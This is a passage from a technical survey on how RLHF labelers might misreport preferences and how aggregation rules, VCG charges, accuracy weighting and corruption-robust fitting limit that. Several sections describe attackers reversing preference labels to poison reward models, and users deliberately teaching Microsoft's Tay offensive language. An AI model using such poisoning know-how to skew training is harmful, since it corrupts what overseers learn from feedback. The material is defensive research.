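The two models also differ in how strongly training favors the best-rated answer. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the system chooses an answer more often as more labels favor it, whereas in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, the policy maximizes the estimated welfare. That difference matters even if the labels are noiseless. Suppose one labeler ranks four answers A, B, C, D, two others rank them B, A, C, D, and each labeler compares all six pairs. Each answer appears in nine comparisons, of which B wins eight and A wins seven. Since the standard fit ranks answers by their win rates, a policy that always picks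 the highest-scoring answer gives B. If the first labeler falsely reports the ranking A, C, D, B, then B wins only six comparisons while A still wins seven, so the policy gives A, that labeler's favorite.

The same lie would backfire if each pair were put to a separate vote. The false labels would make the system choose C over B and D over B more often, although the labeler prefers B to both. The theorem doesn't show that a chatbot is safe from strategic labelers, because it covers a system that chooses between two given answers with probabilities that match the fitted rewards. Chatbots write their own answers, and developers often optimize the reward much harder. The theorem also requires labelers and the trained system to face the same questions, which may not hold if, for example, the developer chooses later pairs in response to earlier labels.

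Voting by issues also reduces welfare, because it ignores how much people care. With noiseless labels, the three labelers make the system choose +1 a third of the time, which gives an average utility of −0.02. Always choosing +1 would give +0.07. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from a random dictatorship has no upper limit. It becomes severe when a few people care a great deal and a large majority leans slightly the other way.

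The researchers then measured the loss using preferences estimated from people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. The language model dataset had 2,387 annotators. The random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best attainable welfare in all four datasets, because such lopsided disagreements did not arise. The researchers assumed that everyone chose sincerely, so their results estimate the welfare lost by using a strategyproof rule but not how much strategic behavior the rule would prevent.

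### Do people change their answers to train an AI system?

In 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it racist, sexist and anti-Semitic language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Treiman, Ho and Kool cite this case in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023) but note that research on such behavior is sparse. They studied it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

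Participants recruited online played 24 rounds as the second player. In each round, another person or an AI system offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10. At the end, participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents.

In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI system they would face in a later session with higher stakes, and 103 people heard nothing about training. Those who thought they were training the system rejected more offers of $3 or less, by about 0.36 standard deviations based on the reported statistics. The two groups treated offers of $4 or more alike.

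Those participants could expect to profit later from a fairer AI system. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group who learned that only other people would face the system they trained.

| Group | Number of people | Difference from the control group in accepting offers of $3 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Trained an AI system they would face | 127 | about 0.62 standard deviations lower |
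| Trained an AI system only others would face | 107 | about 0.69 standard deviations lower |
| Control group, not told of any training | 101 | – |

The two training groups did not differ significantly, so personal gain does not explain the effect. Treiman and colleagues point out that people may have hoped others would return the favor, since everyone expected a second session. Only the training groups saw a webcam icon reminding them that an AI system was learning from them, and some may have acted more fairly because they felt watched.

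The team followed this up with five studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), and again found that people changed their behavior to instill the routines they wanted. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, Washington University in St. Louis. The change persisted after participants learned that their choices no longer trained anything. If that is common, telling labelers that some of their answers won't be used for training may not reveal what they would have chosen if they had never trained a model.

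These experiments are good evidence of a motive to steer the model, but weaker evidence of strategy in Kleine Buening and colleagues' sense. This is because nobody told participants how the AI system would learn, so they could not work out which false report would serve them best. The participants also made choices about money instead of comparing a chatbot's answers.

The participants weren't necessarily dishonest, either. Someone who rejects $3 to teach an AI system fairness is expressing a real preference about how the system should behave. A learner makes a mistake if it treats the rejection as evidence of how much that person wants $3. If labelers have authority to decide how the system should act, the rejection is closer to a vote. Fairness is also an unusually easy goal to agree with, and Treiman warned in an interview with WashU that "other people might have different agendas".

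### One labeler among thousands

The pooled fit in the table tests the objection that a single labeler in a large project has too little influence to bother lying. Honest labelers are evenly split between A and B, strategic labelers always choose B, and everyone supplies the same number of labels. The reference model produces the two answers equally often, and $\tau$ is 0.05, which means strong optimization.

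| Strategic labelers | Share of labels for A | How often the trained policy produces B, relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,000 | 49.95% | 1.04 times |
| 1 of 40 | 48.75% | 2.7 times |
| 100 of 1,000 | 45% | 55 times |

The objection holds when one labeler in a thousand misreports. It is weaker for small teams, such as the 40 contractors Ouyang and colleagues hired for InstructGPT. It also fails if many people want the same thing, as Tay's users did. Strategic labelers can most easily swing a question on which honest labelers are evenly divided. If honest labelers preferred A 73% of the time, even the 100 strategic labelers would leave A with 66% of the labels, and the policy would still almost always produce A.

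Headcounts can also understate a person's influence. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' formula, a labeler's weight on a question is their share of the labels on that question. Someone who supplies 0.1% of all labels but half of the labels on Welsh-language prompts has half the weight on those prompts. Labels on prompts in other languages may dilute this influence, except on features that appear only in Welsh.

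A labeler with little influence over the model should also have little to gain by lying, but even a tiny gain is enough if they expect no penalty, because clicking on the wrong answer takes no more effort than clicking on the right one. People may not weigh the gain at all. The contractor who told Cox about choosing the worst outputs doubted that this made much difference, and Treiman and colleagues' participants gave up money to train a system they would never encounter.

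A developer can estimate how exposed a training method is to misreporting by searching for the false report that would gain a labeler the most. Researchers already do this for auctions run by neural networks, where they call the largest possible gain "regret" (An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*). In the averaging example, the second labeler's regret is 0.8. For a neural network, the search can miss the best lie, and An and Du warn that a weak search makes a method look safer than it is.

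## Aggregation rules and charges that make honesty pay

A developer who finds that labelers can gain by lying can change the rule that combines the labels, tie each labeler's influence to their past accuracy, or charge labelers for the effect of their reports. Each remedy depends on assumptions about what labelers want and what the developer can observe.

### Replacing the average with the median

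In the example where three labelers value formality at +1, −0.4 and −0.4, averaging gave the second labeler a reason to exaggerate. If the developer instead uses the median report, −0.4, the feature is set to −1. The first labeler would prefer +1 but cannot get it, because the median stays at −0.4 whatever that labeler reports. The other two already have the setting they want. Nobody can gain by lying, but total utility is −0.2, whereas a setting of +1 would give +0.2.

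The argument works for any odd number of labelers. If the median has the same sign as a labeler's value, that labeler already gets their favorite setting. If it has the opposite sign, exaggerating doesn't move the median, and reporting a value on the other side of it can only push it further in the wrong direction. The economist Hervé Moulin published the classic result on medians and honest voting in 1980.

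Because only the median's sign affects the setting, the rule amounts to a majority vote on each feature. It can therefore choose a setting with much lower average utility than the alternative. If 51% of people value formality at −0.01 and 49% value it at +1, the median rule gives an average utility of about −0.48, while the opposite setting would give about +0.48.

### A cautious median for RLHF

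In RLHF, a developer has to estimate people's values from noisy comparisons, and people care about many features. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm for this case called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has five steps:

1. Fit each labeler separately. Find the feature weights $\hat\theta_i$ that make labeler $i$'s own $n$ labels most probable.
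2. Allow for error. Form a confidence set $C_i$ of all weights $\theta$ for which $\lVert\hat\theta_i-\theta\rVert_{\Sigma_i}$ is at most about $\sqrt{(d+\log(k/\delta))/n}$. Here $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of labelers and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ measures how much the labeler's pairs differ in each feature, so the set is narrow where they differ a lot.
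3. Take medians. Pick one set of weights from each $C_i$ and take the median of each feature's weights. Doing this for every possible pick gives a set of medians.
4. Score every policy by its lowest average reward under any of these medians.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

The guarantees assume that the developer can adjust the average level of each feature independently, so that the achievable combinations fill a rectangular box. They therefore don't cover trade-offs between features, such as when an answer has room for either examples or caveats and the developer includes whichever has the higher median value.

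| | Value of examples | Value of caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Labeler 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Labeler 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Median, if all are honest | 2 | 3 |
| Median, if labeler 1 reports 5 for examples | 4 | 3 |

If the labelers report honestly, the developer chooses caveats, which are worth 9 in total. If labeler 1 exaggerates, the developer chooses examples, which are worth more to that labeler but only 7 in total.

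A penalty on drift from the reference model also gives labelers a reason to exaggerate, because the policy then depends on the size of the median as well as its sign. Suppose three labelers value formality at −1, +0.1 and +1, and the penalty leads the developer to set the feature equal to the median. The second labeler can move the setting from 0.1 to 1 by reporting +1. This is a serious restriction because standard RLHF includes such a penalty. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted sets of policies to future work.

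The box assumption also lets the algorithm avoid the $1/k$ limit on strategyproof methods. In the proof of that limit, every output has its own feature, so producing one output more often means producing others less often.

### Why honesty depends on coverage

If the developer knew each labeler's reported weights exactly, the algorithm would be strategyproof. With estimated weights, a lie can still pay, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ gains at most

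$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i=\max_{\pi}\big\lVert\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[\phi(x,y)]\big\rVert_{\Sigma_i^{-1}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly the labeler's pairs cover the policy they cover worst.

Estimation error matters most for mild preferences. Suppose one labeler values formality at +2, another at −2 and a third at +0.1, so the third labeler's value is the median. Each compares 100 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair at formality −1 and the other at +1. A 95% confidence interval for the third labeler's value extends about 0.2 in each direction, so it will usually include zero. The data then don't show which direction is better, and the algorithm uses the cautious setting of 0. If the third labeler answers as if their value were 1, the interval excludes zero and they get a setting of +1, which is worth 0.1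 to them.

With 1,600 labels, the interval extends only 0.05 in each direction, and honest answers are almost always enough. In general, only values smaller than about $2/\sqrt n$ remain in doubt, and a labeler with such a small value has little to gain by exaggerating, which is why the bound shrinks with $\sqrt n$. If the answers in each pair differed in formality by 0.2 instead of 2, the interval and the range of preferences worth exaggerating would both be ten times as wide.

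Guarantees about the quality of a policy usually require coverage (how well the compared outputs span what a policy might produce) only for the best policy. Guaranteeing honesty requires coverage for other policies too, because a lie can lead to any policy, including one that nobody would choose on honest reports. To limit what a labeler could gain from such a policy, the developer must be able to infer from the labeler's own pairs how they value it. $\kappa_i$ depends only on the pairs and not on the labelers' answers, so the developer can improve it by choosing more varied pairs.

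The bound is useful only if each person labels many more pairs than there are features. With 10 features and 1,000 labels per person, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.1. Raising the number of features to 4,000, a realistic number for a language model's representation of a text, makes it 2. The bound's constant factor also grows exponentially with the largest possible reward.

### How much welfare the median loses

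If all labelers are honest, the algorithm's average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i\big\lVert\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi^*}[\phi(x,y)]\big\rVert_{\Sigma_i^{-1}},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The first term is the cost of using the median instead of the average, and the second is the cost of estimating everyone's weights. Adding labelers reduces the first term but increases the second. Going from 10 labelers to 40 roughly halves the first, but each person must then label about 16 times as many pairs to keep the second from growing.

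Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the algorithm approaches the best policy as the numbers of labelers and labels grow. But the proof of the first term holds only if the population's median and mean weights are equal, as they are when opinions are symmetric around the average. If a third of a large population values formality at +1 and the rest at −0.4, the median is −0.4 and the mean is about +0.07. Adding labelers doesn't close that gap, and the average loss stays at about 0.13. The sign estimator described earlier needs a similar symmetry because it also follows majorities. The preprint includes proofs for the algorithm but no experiments.

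### Giving accurate labelers more weight

Some questions have answers the developer can check later. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, use these checks to reward honesty without payments, extending a scheme they published in 2025. In one of their examples, a navigation app asks drivers which of two statements about traffic is right and later checks the answer against sensors in the road.

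In each round, labelers report how likely they think it is that the first answer is right. The developer trains the model on a weighted average of these reports. Once the true outcomes are known, each labeler's weight changes from $w_i$ to

$$w_i\Big(1-\alpha\cdot\text{average of }(\text{report}-\text{outcome})^2\Big),$$

where the outcome is 1 if the first answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly weights change. Every weight falls over time, but an accurate labeler's falls more slowly, so their share of the total rises.

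Honest reports minimize the expected penalty. A labeler who thinks the first answer is 60% likely to be right expects a penalty of

$$0.6\times(1-0.6)^2+0.4\times(0-0.6)^2=0.24$$

before multiplying by $\alpha$. Reporting 80% raises it to 0.28, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.40. Other scoring rules can encourage exaggeration. Hao and Duan give the example of a rule that assigns a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to those within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. The same labeler then expects a weight of 0.3 from an honest report but 0.6 from reporting 80% or more.

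### How quickly the weights find the best labeler

Hao and Duan measure success by regret, which here means the squared error of the weighted average, added up over all rounds, minus that of the most accurate single labeler. With $N$ labelers and $T$ rounds, they prove that regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. With five labelers, it is at most 0.12 after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000. Regret also grows no faster than $\sqrt T$ in a version that queries only one labeler per round, picked with probability proportional to their weight.

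The median does worse by this measure because it ignores past accuracy. If one labeler always knows the answer and two others always report 50%, the median is 50% and its squared error is 0.25 in every round. The best labeler's error is zero, so average regret never falls.

More accurate newcomers can overtake established labelers. With five labelers and $\alpha$ set for 500 rounds, a newcomer who starts with half a rival's weight but has an average squared error 0.1 lower catches up in expected weight within about 130 rounds. The scheme also tolerates some mistakes in the recorded outcomes. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the outcomes is wrong, a labeler's best report differs from their true belief by at most $\varepsilon$, and the bound on average regret rises by $2\varepsilon$.

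Hao and Duan also prove that an older rule, Hedge, is not truthful. Hedge multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the squared error and $\eta$ the step size. For small steps, this is almost the same as multiplying by $1-\eta L$. With five labelers, 500 rounds and one prompt per round, a labeler who believes 60% would do best under Hedge by reporting about 60.3%. Such a small lie can hardly explain why Hedge's average regret did not fall as rounds were added in Hao and Duan's simulations.

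In their main language-model test, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had to judge whether a radio channel was busy. Training ran for 20 rounds of 20,000 examples each, and the proposed weights gave a higher win rate than five other rules. The win rate was the share of test prompts that the trained model got right and the original got wrong, so it left out prompts on which training made the model worse. The reports came from radio measurements, not from people who might lie.

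### What the weighting scheme assumes labelers want

Hao and Duan assume that labelers want to maximize their total weight over time, because weight brings influence or pay. They cite evidence that people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lie about their background or experience to get better-paid work. Labelers with that motive have no reason to lie under the scheme.

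A labeler who wants to change the model's behavior might still lie. A round of completely wrong answers reduces their weight by at most a share $\alpha$, or about 5% in the example with five labelers and 500 rounds. They could therefore build a good record and then lie on the questions they care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues make a related criticism of the 2025 version, because they consider it more realistic that labelers care about the final policy than about the intermediate estimates.

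The scheme also needs a correct answer to check. It suits Coyne's evidence role, but not questions of taste or political judgment.

### Charging labelers for their effect on others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism charges people for the harm their reports cause others. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the idea between 1961 and 1973. The developer chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each person then pays the difference between the total value the others could have had without that person and the total value they actually get, both calculated from the others' own reports.

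With the values +1, −0.4 and −0.4, honest reports add up to +0.2, so the developer sets formality to +1. The table shows what happens if the second labeler exaggerates, assuming one unit of utility is worth one unit of money.

| Second labeler's report | Setting | Their utility | Their charge | Utility minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (honest) | +1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| −1 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

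The other two labelers get a total of 0.6 if the setting is +1 and −0.6 if it is −1. By reversing the setting, the second labeler lowers their total by 1.2 and has to pay that amount, which is more than the 0.8 the second labeler gains.

Honesty is best whatever the others report. If $\hat v_j(z)$ is person $j$'s reported value for outcome $z$, labeler $i$ ends up with

$$v_i(z)+\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(z)-\max_{z'}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(z').$$

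Labeler $i$ cannot affect the last term. The first two terms add up to the total that the developer maximizes when the labeler is honest, so the labeler cannot gain by lying.

An honest labeler can still end up with a net loss. The first labeler's report changes the setting from −1 to +1, which leaves the others worse off by 1.6. That labeler therefore pays 1.6 for an outcome worth 1 and ends up at −0.6. This is better than the −1 they would get by claiming not to care, but worse than if the system had never affected them.

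### Charges for a shared language model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a company that trains one model for several groups, such as departments of a firm or hospitals in a city. Each group reports a reward model and how many members it has. The company maximizes the groups' total reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. When it calculates charges, it treats that penalty as one more participant with known preferences.

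Without charges, a group can gain by understating how much it values the answers it likes least. Sun and colleagues prove that this works whatever the other groups report, if the group prefers some answers to others and gives even the worst a positive reward. A second theorem covers most cases where the lowest reward is zero.

For example, suppose one group values answer A at 1 and B at 0.5, while a second group of the same size has the opposite preferences. The original model produces A and B equally often, and $\tau$ is 0.5.

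| First group's report for B | Trained model produces A | Value to first group | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 73% | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

Sun and colleagues prove that honest reports of both preferences and group size are always best under these charges. An honest group also never pays more than the model is worth to it, but this guarantee depends on their assumption that rewards cannot be negative. Without that assumption, an honest group can pay more than the model is worth to it, as the first labeler in the formality example shows.

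The developer has little freedom to choose other charges. With the usual drift penalty, any other rule that makes honesty best can only add to or subtract from the VCG charge an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. If the developer never pays the groups, it cannot charge less than the VCG amount.

Calculating the charges exactly requires one extra training run for each group, to find out what the company would have done without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The first uses saved versions of the model from the main training run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee that honesty is optimal. The second stops the extra runs early, which keeps honesty optimal but may leave the company owing a group money.

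They tested the charges with Meta's openly available Llama-2 7B model and two simulated groups. In one test, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humor. In the second test, the groups cared about the quality and the faithfulness of summaries. To save computation, the company chose among blends of models trained for each group. Exaggerating its preferences or size raised the value a group got from the model but raised its charge by more, so honesty was best in every case. The theory guarantees this result when the company picks the best available blend, so the more informative finding is that simple lies would have benefited the groups if there had been no charges.

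Errors in the reported reward models weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the company's version of each reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the reported one, a group with $w_i$ members gains at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by misreporting its preferences.

### Calculating charges from comparisons

Most labelers couldn't write down a reward model, so in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) estimate people's values from comparisons instead. They study how to allocate resources, for example when an electricity grid pays households to heat their rooms at different times. The planner picks an informative set of comparisons, fits a Bradley-Terry model to each household's answers and calculates VCG payments from the fitted costs.

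After $K$ comparisons per household, a household can gain at most on the order of $1/\sqrt K$ by lying, up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds for any lies, including strategies that change from one question to the next, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues consider only labelers whose answers all fit one set of false weights. Landolt and colleagues also don't need the box assumption. When the planner keeps learning over $T$ rounds, the total gain from lying grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$, so the average gain per round approaches zero.

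They simulated households that misstated their costs and compared VCG with paying each household the cost it reported. After 1,000 comparisons per household, a household that overstated its cost parameters by 0.2 gained up to 0.22 when paid its reported cost, but at most 0.01 under VCG. The largest gain from any lie they tried under VCG was 0.03. The test involved no people and no language model.

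Payments are amounts of money, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined matters here. Landolt and colleagues fix it by assuming that each household has an option that costs it nothing. They also assume the planner knows how reliably each household chooses. A developer who used this method for RLHF without knowing how reliably each labeler chooses could mistake a careful labeler for one with a lot at stake and calculate the wrong charges.

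In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) collect more detailed feedback by asking each labeler to divide 100% among the candidate answers according to how much they like them. This avoids assuming how rewards produce choices. A labeler's utility falls as the combined distribution moves away from their own and as the developer charges them more.

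Without the cost, a labeler could exaggerate. If one labeler honestly gives answer A 70% and two others give it 50%, the average is 57%. By reporting 100% instead, the first labeler raises the average to 67%, close to the 70% they want. Park and colleagues design the cost so that honest reporting is each labeler's best choice, and show that the rule for combining the reports maximizes social welfare. But the result depends on labelers caring how far the combined distribution is from their own, and it requires a way to make them bear the cost.

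### Who would pay the charges

The table compares the remedies on what they require and what they sacrifice.

| Remedy | What labelers want | What the developer needs | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious median | A model that suits them | Features that can vary independently and many labels per person | Can be large if a minority cares much more |
| Weights based on accuracy | Influence or pay | Answers that can be checked later | Not measured, since the goal is accuracy |
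| VCG charges | A model that suits them, at low cost | Values on a common money scale and a way to collect | None if estimates are exact and charges count as transfers |

Charging is most realistic in the setting Sun and colleagues describe, where the groups are customers who already share the cost of training. Contractors like those in Project Lily expect to be paid and could leave if they were charged. A developer could instead pay everyone a fixed fee and deduct the charges, which keeps honesty optimal because the fee doesn't depend on the report. In the formality example, a fee of 1.6 would cover any of the three labelers' charges. The developer would pay out 4.8 in fees and collect 1.6 in charges to get an outcome worth only 0.4 more in total than the median's, although part of the fees might replace ordinary wages.

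Landolt and colleagues note that VCG payments generally don't sum to zero. If the developer keeps the money, the labelers as a group may prefer the median, even though it gives them a worse model. In the example, they get −0.2 under the median and −1.4 under VCG after paying the charges. Refunding the charges can restore the incentive to lie if a labeler's refund depends on their own report.

Charges also let people buy influence, which is hard to defend if labelers are supposed to have authority as members of the public. A richer labeler can truthfully report a higher value in money, even if they care no more than anyone else. A median gives richer and poorer labelers the same influence.

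VCG also protects only against individual lies. If the second and third labelers in the formality example both report −1, the setting changes to −1 and neither pays anything, because for each of them the other's false report cancels the first labeler's +1, leaving no harm in the remaining reports to charge for. Each gains 0.8, and the first labeler loses 2. Hao and Duan point out that the median resists such groups when people disagree along a single dimension and like outcomes less the further they are from their favorite.

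## Weighting and filtering labels after collection

Medians and charges have to be in place before labelers answer. A developer with a finished dataset can't change labelers' incentives, but can still decide how much each label should count. The developer can estimate how reliable each labeler is, or fit the reward in a way that limits the effect of a small share of bad labels, whoever supplied them.

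### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If several people judged each pair, their pattern of agreement is evidence of who is reliable. The standard way to estimate reliability from this pattern is expectation-maximization, which Dawid and Skene applied to the problem in 1979. In the simplest version, every pair has one truly better answer, and labeler $j$ picks it with probability $a_j$, independently of the other labelers.

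1. Guess the better answer in each pair, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each labeler's accuracy as the share of their labels that match the guesses, counting uncertain guesses by their probability. If a labeler's three choices have a 90%, 80% and 40% chance of being right, their estimated accuracy is 70%.
3. Guess again, giving each vote a weight of $\ln\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}$. If neither answer was more likely at the outset, the weights for A minus the weights for B are the log-odds that A is better.
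4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Labelers with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% get weights of about 2.2, 0.85 and 0. If the first prefers A and the other two prefer B, the log-odds for A are $2.2 - 0.85 - 0 = 1.35$, so the probability that A is better is 79%.

The method estimates each labeler's accuracy from how often labelers agree. Two labelers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ agree with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(2a-1)(2b-1)$. If the third labeler's accuracy is 80% instead of 50%, the first and second labelers agree 66% of the time, the first and third 74%, and the second and third 62%. Assuming every labeler does better than chance, only accuracies of 90%, 70% and 80% produce these rates. With the coin-flipper as the third labeler, the rates are 66%, 50% and 50%. Swapping the first two labelers' accuracies would produce the same rates, so the method needs at least three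 informative labelers to identify the most accurate one.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that allows ties and gives each labeler a separate error rate for each true answer. It drops pairs whose most probable answer is a tie and gives the rest more weight when reliable labelers agree. It measures this agreement by weighting labelers by accuracy instead of log-odds. In the example with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%, A therefore gets only 43% of the weighted vote, and the pair counts as almost maximally disputed even though A is probably better.

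They trained two models on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. The baselines, direct preference optimization (DPO) and the related methods SimPO and IPO, used labels that counted every annotator equally. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to difficult requests with GPT-4's.

| Data and method | Llama-3-8B, equal weights | Reliability weights | Qwen2.5-7B, equal weights | Reliability weights |
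|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.9% | – | 74.4% | – |
| MultiPref, DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 51.9% | 53.1% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 35.0% | 36.7% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 6.1% | 26.1% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 40.0% | 41.8% | 76.4% | 78.5% |

Ten of the twelve win rates rose, four of them statistically significantly. The largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model worse, and there the reliability weights recovered only part of the loss. Much of the benefit may come from dropping doubtful pairs. On MultiPref, removing the pairs that labelers said they were least confident about raised Llama's DPO result to 45.2% without any estimate of reliability.

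The reliability estimates are rough. In MultiPref, the lowest scores belonged mostly to people who had labeled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labelers, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label listed for every pair as coming from one person, the second as coming from another, and so on.

### When each pair has only one label

Most preference data has one label per pair, so agreement between labelers has to be measured through a shared reward model. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each labeler their own $\beta$ between −1 and 1 in the Bradley-Terry model and fits it together with the rewards. Labelers who click at random should get a $\beta$ near 0, which removes their influence.

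The method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly on a dataset of 250,249 judgments of which of two faces is older, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The dataset's creators had already removed people who failed test questions with known answers, so few unreliable labelers remained. When the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the ordinary fit deteriorated sharply, while methods that estimated labeler reliability deteriorated much less. Reliability weighting therefore seems most useful when nobody has screened the labelers.

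Users who rate a chatbot's replies are hard to screen, because each judges answers to their own questions. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two replies with different models, one stronger than the other. Suppose careful users prefer the stronger model's reply with probability $\mu = 0.74$. Under the coin-flip model of effort described earlier, a user who reads only a share $\eta = 0.2$ of the pairs picks that reply 55% of the time. Fifty labels are usually enough to tell such a user from an attentive one. But $\mu$ and $\eta$ can't both be determined from the choices alone. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be attentive with $\mu = 0.6$, or could read a fifth of the pairs with $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li therefore assume that the developer knows $\mu$, for example from a few dozen expert judgments.

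In a test on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each, the filter kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. In four experiments, models trained with DPO on the filtered labels beat the original model 64–73% of the time, compared with 58–67% for models trained on all the labels. When the same model wrote both replies, filtering made no difference, because attentive and careless users both split their choices evenly. All the attentive choices came from a reward model, so the simulated users differed in attention but not in preferences.

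### Guarantees against a corrupted share of labels

Robust methods handle noisy labels without rating the labelers. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides them into methods that assume a particular kind of noise and methods that guard against the worst case. The first kind is simple if the assumption holds. For example, if each label has a known 10% chance of being reversed, and response A wins 68.4% of its recorded comparisons with response B, then A's true share is $(0.684-0.1)/0.8 = 73\%$.

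An attacker who chooses which labels to reverse is harder to correct for. If A wins 63% of comparisons and the attacker may have reversed up to a tenth of them, A's share before the attack could be anywhere from 53% to 73%, and the reward gap from 0.12 to 1. Collecting more data won't narrow that range if the attacker can reverse the same fraction of it.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, gave the first guarantees for RLHF under such attacks. Their attacker inspects the whole dataset and then changes a share $\varepsilon$ of it in any way, including the outputs being compared. The learner fits the reward to the most plausible part of the data:

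$$\max_{\theta}\ \max_{S:\,|S|=(1-\varepsilon)n}\ \sum_{i\in S}\log P_\theta(\text{label } i).$$

In practice, the method fits a model, sets aside the fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels that are least probable under the model, fits again, and repeats. It then picks a policy that does well under every reward function close to the estimate. If the comparisons cover all features well, the loss in true reward grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Under weaker coverage conditions, the bound on this loss grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so making corruption a hundred times rarer lowers the bound about tenfold or threefold, respectively.

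Trimming the least probable labels exaggerates the majority preference when nobody has attacked the data. If honest labelers prefer A to B 73% of the time, the least probable labels are honest votes for B. Removing a tenth of all labels, all of them votes for B, raises A's share to 81% and the fitted gap between A and B from 1 to about 1.5.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every label but reduce the influence of some of them. They add a learned correction $\delta_i$ to the log-odds of each label and a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ to the training loss. If the reward model scores the recorded winner 4 below the loser and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the best correction is about 6.2, which reduces the label's influence on the rewards to about a tenth of what it was.

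They prove that the learner recovers the true reward if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset, for example from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. But the theorem sets the penalty so high that, in the objective as the paper states it, any correction adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss. Every $\delta_i$ is then zero and the theorem describes an ordinary fit, so the evidence for the corrections comes from experiments. In simulated robot tasks with three kinds of faulty labels, the method beat standard RLHF throughout. A DPO version also beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarization, as judged by the language model Claude 3.

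### What newer work has added

In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) tighten the bounds for corrupted labels and extend them to DPO. Without full coverage, the bound on RLHF's loss grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, but this result assumes that only the labels can be corrupted, not the outputs. They also report an error in Mandal and colleagues' proof for full coverage. The correct bound has an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards.

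Labelers can protect their privacy by reversing their answers at random, for example 27% of the time, and the learner can correct for this on average. At that rate, the correction multiplies differences by about 2.2, so an attacker who reverses a tenth of the labels after the privacy step can shift the estimated share of each answer by about 22 percentage points. If the attack comes before the privacy step, the shift is at most about 10 points.

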